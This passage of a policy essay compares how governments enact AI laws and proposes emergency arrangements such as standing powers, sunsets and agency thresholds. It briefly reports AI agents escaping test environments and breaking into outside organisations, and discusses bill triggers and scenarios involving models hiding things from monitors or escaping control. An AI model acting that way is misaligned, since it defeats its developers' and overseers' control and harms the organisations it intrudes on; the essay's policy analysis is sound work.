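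Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. The two states also copied each other. Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that SB 53 resembled the bill already on Hochul's desk. New York then rewrote its law to resemble SB 53.

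New York did keep some features that California's law lacks. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under the Act, so officials can update at least part of it without a vote in the legislature (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours. On the earlier tests of quality, the rewrite made the law cheaper and possibly easier to update but weakened the incentive to comply. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than 18 months after the legislature passed it.

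Colorado, another state under unified Democratic control, had a similar experience. Governor Jared Polis signed a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024 while publicly asking legislators to fix it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. Governors seem to find it easier to sign a bill they dislike from their own party and reopen it later than to veto it, though Newsom's veto was the exception among these three.

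### A large majority and no bill

Britain is the hardest case to square with the idea that unified control makes governments act quickly. The governing party has had a majority in the House of Commons since before ChatGPT appeared, and the House of Lords can only delay most bills. But the Conservatives, the first of two parties to govern in that period, did not want a new law. Their March 2023 white paper proposed that existing regulators apply a set of general principles, with no new statute at first.

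Labour then won 411 of the 650 seats in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the government's programme, repeated the commitment in vaguer terms. Ministers had published no bill by the end of 2025, almost 18 months later.

Nobody in Parliament was blocking an AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Both reasons reflect the government's own preferences. A prime minister with a majority of that size can pass almost any law within months, but can also drop a planned bill with little resistance, since few MPs in the governing party will rebel over a bill that hasn't been introduced.

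### Korea legislates during an impeachment

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an Assembly controlled by the opposition Democratic Party from the day he took office in May 2022. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The next day it impeached the acting president. The second acting president's government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

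Few governments have been more divided, but the AI law passed almost unanimously because the parties had little to fight about. Much of the Act promotes the industry through support for data centres, research and small companies, which both parties wanted. It also requires companies to label some AI-generated content, manage risks in uses such as health care and hiring, and take safety measures for very large models.

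The text also built on earlier bills, which Korean legislators had been introducing since 2020. A subcommittee agreed on a merged version in February 2023, but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly combined 19 bills. Some of the earlier bills date from the two years before Yoon took office, when the Democratic Party held both the presidency and the Assembly. They did not pass then either, although AI was a much less urgent subject.

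The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is tiny for a law that covers global technology companies, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But the Act lets the government set and change the computing threshold for large models by decree, without the Assembly. This is the reverse of what the American studies of delegation would predict, because a hostile legislature gave the Korean executive a power that California's Democrats took away from a Democratic attorney general.

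### The EU moves slowly, then quickly

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission can now enforce with fines, took effect before those of any other democracy in the table. The main reason is that the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators only had to add a chapter to a bill they were already negotiating, and the Parliament's June 2023 version included duties for the companies behind such models. The Act still took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force.

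The nudification ban was much faster. In early January 2026, users of X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. In March, the Council and the Parliament each added a ban on AI tools that do this to their negotiating positions. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment became law on 27 July. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child abuse, began to apply on 2 December.

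No party holds a majority in the European Parliament, where the largest group has about a quarter of the seats, and most laws need the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. The law took about seven months even though it needed the support of many parties and governments.

They were quick because the ban was added to another bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Governments and companies badly wanted that postponement, and it would have been far less useful after August. The amendment took effect six days before the deadline. Kirkland and Phillips found that US states with divided governments pass their budgets faster when missing the deadline is costly, and something similar seems to have happened here.

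A ban on one kind of abuse became law together with a delay of 12 to 16 months in broader safety duties. Legislators would probably have postponed those duties anyway, so the ban may not have caused any extra delay. The ban still left apps legal under the AI Act for most of the year.

Governments responded faster when they could use existing law. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, under a 2022 law on online platforms. In Britain, Parliament had made it a crime in 2025 to create sexual images of adults without their consent, and ministers brought the offence into force in early February, about five weeks after the scandal began. The same government had not written a frontier AI bill in 18 months, but in this case the law had already passed and the victims were in the news.

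### Speed without party competition

China's rules for generative AI took effect 126 days after the draft was published, which shows how fast a government can act when it does not need a legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the draft on 11 April 2023 and invited comments for a month. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

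The speed of the Interim Measures is weak evidence about one-party lawmaking, because they are a regulation. The closer American comparison is an agency rule or the Commerce Department's directive of June 2026, which took three days. A general AI law, which would have to go through China's legislature, has moved much more slowly. It appeared in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan. The regulator could also copy from its own recent rules on AI-generated images and video, which had come into force in January 2023.

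The final text was clearly milder than the draft:

| Subject | April draft | Final text in July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products for the public | Services to the public only, with an exemption for internal research and use |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take measures to improve these qualities |
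| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
| Review before release | All services to the public | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | No amounts of its own, only references to other laws |

Some of the changes fixed drafting errors. No company could have guaranteed that a language model's output, or the billions of web pages it learns from, was true. Companies and academics identified this problem during a month of comments, without an opposition party, which supports the view that consultation catches mistakes even on a short schedule.

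But consultation catches only the mistakes that people can safely point out. The final text still requires output to uphold "core socialist values". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and do less to prevent catastrophes. The regulator was free to move quickly, and it did so on the hazard that worried the government most, political speech. China's cybersecurity standards body has since issued non-binding guidance on AI emergencies, first as a draft in December 2024 and then in final form in September 2025.

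### Which American states pass AI laws?

The 50 states offer a much larger sample, in which party matters more for proposing AI laws than for passing them. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, found that younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills in 2025. Many of those bills stalled. Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI laws over five years, 43 in total, and California was not among the top ten, according to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*. In 2025 Republicans controlled the whole government in Texas and Georgia, and Democrats did in Maryland.

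The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 AI bills signed into law in 2025, about 21% of those active. States that Donald Trump had won passed 62% of these laws and make up 62% of all states (31 of 50), so by this measure they passed AI laws at the same rate as the states he lost. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, counted only 159 AI laws that year, presumably because they define the term more narrowly. They also found that the parties increasingly legislate about different things.

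Raw counts can also mislead because one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 38 states in 2025. Even if unified control made no difference, about three-quarters of all state laws would come from those states.

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, used event history analysis of every state from 2017 to 2022 to estimate what made a state more likely to adopt an AI law. Such laws were still rare, with 181 bills and only 27 enactments between 2018 and 2022. States under unified Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt one, but the evidence met only the loose 10% standard of significance. In a version that scored how far each bill had got, the estimated effect was 1.9 times its standard error, just under the usual threshold of about two. Unified Democratic control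 had no clear effect on whether legislators introduced AI bills. Unemployment and inflation were better predictors, and both were associated with fewer AI laws.

The variable compares unified Democratic states with all the others, so unified Republican states sit in the same group as divided ones. The study therefore can't distinguish whether unified control helps or Democrats favor regulating AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, read the same finding as showing that unified control does not explain adoption, which is a slightly stronger conclusion than the data support. Their survey of 129 legislators and studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois suggest that AI had broad support in both parties until about 2022, and that this support has narrowed since. The earlier study's data end around 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

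Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covers more recent years and over 600 bills. Bills did significantly better when their sponsor's party held both the legislature and the governorship. This may only show that majorities ignore the minority's bills, not that unified control itself makes a difference.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a unified state and a divided state each consider 100 AI bills and pass ten. In the unified state, the governing party sponsors 60 of the bills, and nine of those pass. In the divided state, no party controls the whole government. Sponsors whose party controls the whole government then succeed 15% of the time (9 of 60), and all other sponsors about 8% (11 of 140). Kim's kind of comparison would show a large advantage for sponsors from governing parties, even though the two states passed the same number of laws.

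The largest study, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, gives evidence against party control as the explanation. It examined which of 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 reached a floor vote, and which of those became law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to reaching a floor vote, and bipartisan support was decisive in whether a bill then became law. That agrees with Curry and Lee's finding that successful bills in Congress usually have votes from the minority party, though a bill may also attract both parties because it is modest.

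There is some evidence that divided control makes state AI bills less likely to pass. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of state characteristics associated with 386 bills not passing. One was a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state, where they suspect that Republican legislators refuse to give the governor a victory. But this was the weakest of four combinations, and the study measured how a state votes rather than which party controls its legislature. A stronger combination was high income and Democratic-leaning voters, which describes California and New York well. Many of the bills were still pending in October 2025, so some of those counted as failures may only have been slow.

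Governors have vetoed AI bills under both unified and divided party control. In March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI from a Democratic legislature, six months after Newsom vetoed an AI bill from his own party.

### What else fits the dates

Whether a government already had a draft explains the order of the general laws at least as well as party control does. The EU had a bill before ChatGPT appeared, South Korea had several, and SB 53 could build on the failed SB 1047. Britain had promised legislation but published no text. Wiener's SB 1047 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it reached the governor's desk by day 669 without a comparable head start.

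The fastest laws passed quickly because they were narrow. South Korea's scandal over fake sexual images on the messaging service Telegram broke in late August 2024. The Assembly passed tougher penalties on 26 September, and they were in force by mid-October. The same divided government spent two years on its general AI law. The narrow laws addressed one obvious harm with identifiable victims, and almost no one opposed them.

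Even among laws on this subject, speed doesn't follow party control. South Korea needed about 50 days, the EU about 335, and the US about 580 for its Take It Down Act. Part of the gap comes from the triggers, since the Korean and European scandals were national news from the start and the American one began at a single school. South Korea was also extending an offence it had created in 2020, while Congress had to write a new one.

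Lobbying had its clearest effect where one party was in charge. In California and New York, companies had no opposition party to work through, so they concentrated on the governor, and in both states the final law had much lower penalties than an earlier version. Some of the industry's complaints were reasonable, so it is difficult to tell pressure from persuasion. Brennen and colleagues think the federal Republican attempt to stop states from regulating AI spurred Democratic states, including New York, to act, while Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that it may have reduced the number of states that pass AI laws at all.

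## What lets a government act quickly without writing bad rules?

Legislatures can do much of the slow work before an emergency, whichever party is in power when it happens. They can grant powers in advance, attach safeguards to rushed laws, leave technical thresholds to an agency, and pay officials to prepare plans and drafts. Governments have tried all four in other fields, with mixed results. The US still has no power designed for the hardest AI case, a dangerous flaw in a model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

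### Powers granted in advance

Standing powers let officials act without a vote, and many American ones work through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president gains access to nearly 150 of them by declaring an emergency, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024).

Congress intended to be able to end a national emergency by majority vote in both chambers, without the president's agreement. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that kind of vote invalid, so Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but only about a month before President Biden planned to end it. According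 to the Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive*, President Carter's 1979 declaration about Iran was still in force decades later.

Export-control law is even easier to use, because officials don't have to declare an emergency. The 2018 Act also exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review. That helps explain how the department could restrict Anthropic's models within three days in June 2026, and why the company had so few ways to contest it. The department did act under a law, but Representative Lori Trahan was mostly right about the process when she described the action as "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

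The European Commission has had more orderly powers since 2 August 2026. It alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can first see the file and answer the preliminary findings (procedures summarised in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

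The Commission's first case has been slow. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and requested more (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December, 126 days after the powers began, the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The procedure seems better suited to punishing a company than to stopping a model within days, though the case doesn't show how fast the Commission could move in an emergency.

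#### Two American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep a working way to shut their systems down. If the homeland security secretary found that a "covered incident" had occurred, he or she could, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order anything from cutting off one user to a full shutdown. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

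The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The secretary would have to report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for that.

The bill's weak point is its trigger, which requires an incident that has already happened outside structured testing. Unintended conduct by a model counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A model hiding something from its monitors, or pursuing a goal nobody intended, also counts, with no minimum harm. An agent that strayed from its task might therefore qualify, but a published method for bypassing a model's safeguards would not until something went wrong.

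In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors present the bill as a response to events in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill as drafted probably would not have applied then, because officials feared an attack but had not reported one.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would let the government act before any harm occurs, but only through a judge. The Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a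 safety backlash*. No other agency could suspend a model.

The judge would decide "without deference" to the department, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would arguably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. He reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from an erratic government. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, points out that the judge would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording that overrides state laws, and has suggested that future proposals would address some other complaints.

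#### Can legislators describe an emergency they haven't seen?

The Miller Center identifies the definition of an emergency as the main difficulty with standing powers. A narrow definition may prevent the government from acting when it needs to, and a loose one encourages constant use. The Lieu–Moran trigger is both too narrow and too loose.

*Regulating During Emergencies* (Barsa and Dana 2021) argues that presidents also use emergencies to push unrelated rules. Its main example is an Environmental Protection Agency proposal to limit the health research that regulators could rely on. The agency greatly expanded the proposal at the start of the pandemic, when few people were paying attention.

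The best answer is to make a power easy to start and hard to prolong. The foundation's testimony describes a reform that would end an emergency after a set period unless both chambers voted to continue it. The Miller Center suggests letting a declaration last until 60 days into the next session of Congress. Both periods are too long for an order against one AI model, but the same principle applies. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders in other disputes, some within hours, and an order made without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days.

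### Rushed laws with safeguards

If officials lack the power they need, a legislature may have to pass a law within days. Safeguards can then make up for some of the scrutiny it skips. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it, and a compulsory review gives them some evidence before they decide.

In 2009 the House of Lords Constitution Committee, which examines British bills for constitutional problems, set out questions for any minister who wants to fast-track one:

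- Why is speed necessary, and what justifies it for each part of the bill?
- Could existing law do the job?
- Has the government left as much time as possible for scrutiny?
- Have outside groups and the relevant parliamentary committees had a chance to influence it?
- Does the bill have a sunset clause and a plan for later review, and if not, why not?

Ministers usually answer in the notes they publish with the bill. The questions have no legal force, and a minister with a majority can answer them badly and carry on. But asking them about each part of a bill could help keep out the unrelated proposals that urgent laws attract.

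Britain's Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act shows how an expiry date and a required review can lead lawmakers to reconsider a rushed law. In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive behind Britain's rules on how long phone and internet companies keep customer records. Ministers waited three months, then introduced a replacement on 14 July that became law on 17 July. The Act was set to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the independent reviewer of terrorism laws to examine surveillance powers generally. His report came out in June 2015. Parliament spent much of 2016 on a full replacement and passed it about a month before the Act was due to expire.

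The High Court ruled in July 2015 that part of the 2014 Act was unlawful, as critics of hasty laws would have expected. But the Act was due to expire, and Parliament had a review to work from. The three-month wait is harder to excuse, since the government could have used that time for ordinary scrutiny.

The usual objection to sunset clauses is that renewal becomes routine, and the PATRIOT Act supports this. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree.

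A sunset works better if letting the law expire would hurt both sides. In *Legislating Crisis*, Kamin (2017) studied deadlines that Congress creates for itself, such as government shutdowns and the federal debt limit. He argues that they help legislators coordinate and enforce deals, but that the threatened damage should be no larger than needed to make them act. He tentatively defends shutdowns but thinks the threat of breaching the debt limit is too dangerous. The expiry of an AI testing law would probably be a moderate threat by comparison.

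Expiry also changes what legislators can agree on. In the worked example with a lax president, a flawed law at 45 cannot be amended because it lies inside the gridlock interval. If the law expires and policy falls back to 10, 67 legislators would override a veto to pass a replacement, provided their leaders allow a vote.

The Miller Center recommends sunsets of four to five years for laws passed in a crisis. That is too long for the technical parts of an AI law because models improve so quickly. Legislators could let the law's basic duties expire after a few years and its thresholds after a few months, but only if someone other than the legislature can renew the thresholds.

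### A short law and a list that officials can change

A statute can describe a hazard in general words and let an agency fill in the details. American drug law has worked this way for decades because chemists can slightly alter an illegal drug and sell the result as a new one. Since 1984 the attorney general has been able to ban a substance temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The ban now lasts two years and can be extended for a third while officials gather evidence for a permanent decision.

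Officials can use this power fairly quickly, and they have sometimes corrected mistakes quickly too. In August 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration announced that it would ban kratom, a plant that some people take for pain. Users and members of Congress protested, and the agency withdrew the plan six weeks later. The government has done worse at keeping temporary bans temporary. In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned a whole class of chemical relatives of fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the ban, despite scientists' complaints that it obstructed research, and made it permanent in 2025.

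Some AI rules and bills already use the same method. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the homeland security secretary would annually update which companies and systems it covers. The EU can directly designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

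LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its comments on the draft of California's expert report that any threshold will become outdated. It may keep covering models that turn out to be harmless, or miss smaller models that better training methods have made dangerous. LawAI also warned that provisions for updating thresholds tend to drop out of bills unless someone pushes for them, as later happened with California's SB 53.

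Opponents object that unelected officials would decide what companies may sell. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can address both problems by defining the agency's power clearly. The Supreme Court upheld the drug power in 1991 because Congress had named the hazard and listed what officials must consider. An AI law could do the same and require the agency to publish its reasons. Yearly updates might still be too slow for a test of hacking ability.

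### Plans, drafts and exercises

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would cope with three emergencies. In one, an AI system that speeds up research escapes human control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees of the AI company are worried but don't know whom in government to tell.

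Their recommendations deal largely with such practical gaps. They want regular interviews with company staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and resident inspectors at AI companies, like the ones at nuclear plants. They also propose response plans with stated triggers, and drills to test them.

A government can still plan for the wrong emergency. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's influenza plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests basing plans on what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies.

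Their method covers four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, to get eight scenarios. Raters then assess 65 government abilities, such as mobilising institutions or containing a deployed model, against each scenario. They judge whether the ability applies, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also score its likely effectiveness and side effects.

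The pilot rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, so its rankings mean little. In most cases, the raters judged that a government could not use the ability in time without preparing. This problem looked worse for loss of control than for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could help. Some forms of coordination ranked near the top under almost every set of priorities. If that holds up in a larger study, parties that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on some preparations.

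In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic, which showed that its plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. Much of the follow-up was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, but officials had drafted an emergency bill, and ministers based the Coronavirus Act on it. Parliament passed the Act within six days in March 2020, with a two-year limit and a House of Commons vote every six months.

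The draft saved time even though the disease was not flu, which partly answers the objection about preparing for the wrong emergency. But it didn't prevent errors. Police used a power meant for potentially infectious people against others, and prosecutors who reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act found that all of them were wrong.

### A flaw reported on Thursday

Suppose a company releases a model on a Tuesday. On Thursday a security firm shows officials a way past its safeguards that would let anyone use it to break into hospital networks. Nobody seems to have done so yet, and the company says that other public models can do the same things. Officials must decide by Friday. (The timing matches that of the June 2026 directive.)

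| Arrangement | Who could act by Friday | Evidence | Appeal | How an error ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, existing US law | Commerce secretary | The department's own judgement, unpublished | Very little in court | The department reverses itself |
| European Commission | AI Office, by requesting documents or restrictions | Company documents, later its own tests | Reply to findings, then EU courts | Commission or court drops the measure |
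| Lieu–Moran bill | Nobody until an incident occurs | An incident outside testing | Secretary, and a federal appeals court | Secretary or court cancels the order |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, by asking a judge | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | The case is in court from the start | Judge refuses or lifts the order |
| Fast-track law | Probably nobody | Whatever persuades a majority | Courts, where they can review statutes | Amendment, repeal or sunset |
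| Agency threshold | The agency, if its rules already cover the model | A failed test | Whatever the statute provides | Agency changes the test |
| Plans and drafts | Whoever already has the power, but sooner | Faster checks of the flaw | None of their own | Officials follow a rehearsed reversal |

Only the export-control letter would reliably stop the model on Friday, and it offers the company the least protection. The Commission could ask for restrictions, but if the company refused, enforcing them would take much longer. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, officials would have to wait for an attack. If one came on Friday morning and the secretary ordered a shutdown, the company would have until Sunday to object and might wait until the following Friday for an answer, with the model switched off throughout.

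Under Anthropic's draft, an independent evaluator who found the flaw would have 72 hours to report it. If the evaluator finished work on Thursday, the report might not arrive until Sunday. Here the security firm has already told officials, so they could go to court on Friday. They would have difficulty proving that the risk was imminent when nobody had used the flaw.

A legislature could help only after the weekend, by confirming or cancelling what officials had done. An agency with a flexible threshold could have helped most before Tuesday, by requiring a test of the safeguards. Neither would help much on Friday if the model had passed that test and the flaw was new.

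Officials who had prepared a plan would know whom to call at the company on Thursday night. Government testers could try to reproduce the flaw overnight and check whether rival models share it. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking the model does users 3 units of harm a week, and that the flaw, if serious, does 5 units a week. A two-week block would do 6 units of harm. If officials think there is an even chance that the flaw is serious, the block prevents 5 units on average and isn't worth it, but if overnight tests raise that chance to 80%, it prevents 8 on average and is worth it.

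Lawmakers could combine the better parts of these arrangements by letting the executive issue an order for at most 14 days if it found in writing that the flaw was real and that the order covered every model with the same problem. The company could go before a judge within 48 hours, and the judge could see secret evidence and consider the harm from acting and from waiting. The order would expire unless the judge extended it. Officials might still block a harmless model, but the mistake would last days or weeks, and they would have to explain it.

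### Who would pass these measures, and who would check them?

None of the four arrangements needs unified control. A Democratic Congress passed the National Emergencies Act under a Republican president, and Congress created the temporary drug power when Ronald Reagan was president and Democrats controlled the House. A coalition government passed Britain's 2014 surveillance law with the opposition's support. Plans and exercises need money and staff but usually no new law, and the Lords committee's questions needed no law either.

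Party control does affect the terms. Sunset clauses and court review are probably easier to get under divided government, while broad agency discretion is probably easier to get under unified control. The 14-day order above would need some of both, so it is a plausible bargain for 2027, though Trump could still veto it.

Standing powers are the most dangerous of the four when legislators won't check their own party's president. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a procedural rule that suspended the deadline for acting on resolutions to end the emergencies behind Trump's new tariffs, which kept members from forcing a vote. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise those tariffs, about a year after the first of them took effect. Divided government doesn't guarantee an effective check either, as the 2019 vote on the border wall showed. Automatic expiry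 and a quick court hearing protect people better than oversight that depends on the majority's willingness to act.

A loyal majority can also renew a law with a sunset, although it must vote in public to do so. Legislators can reduce this risk by setting the expiry date a few months after the next election, when a different majority may decide whether to renew it. Thresholds set by an agency are safer if the statute lists the criteria and lets companies challenge a decision in court. Plans do little harm whoever is in power, since they give officials no new power.

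Most of these checks guard against an executive that does too much. But a president who doubts the danger may do nothing, and American courts rarely force an agency to act. Legislators of the president's party may not push for action, and the opposition may never learn that officials received a warning. A law could require a written decision within a set number of days whenever a stated trigger is met, and require that the reasons be sent to senior members of both parties. The president could still decline to act, but the opposition would know about the warning and could ask for a different decision.
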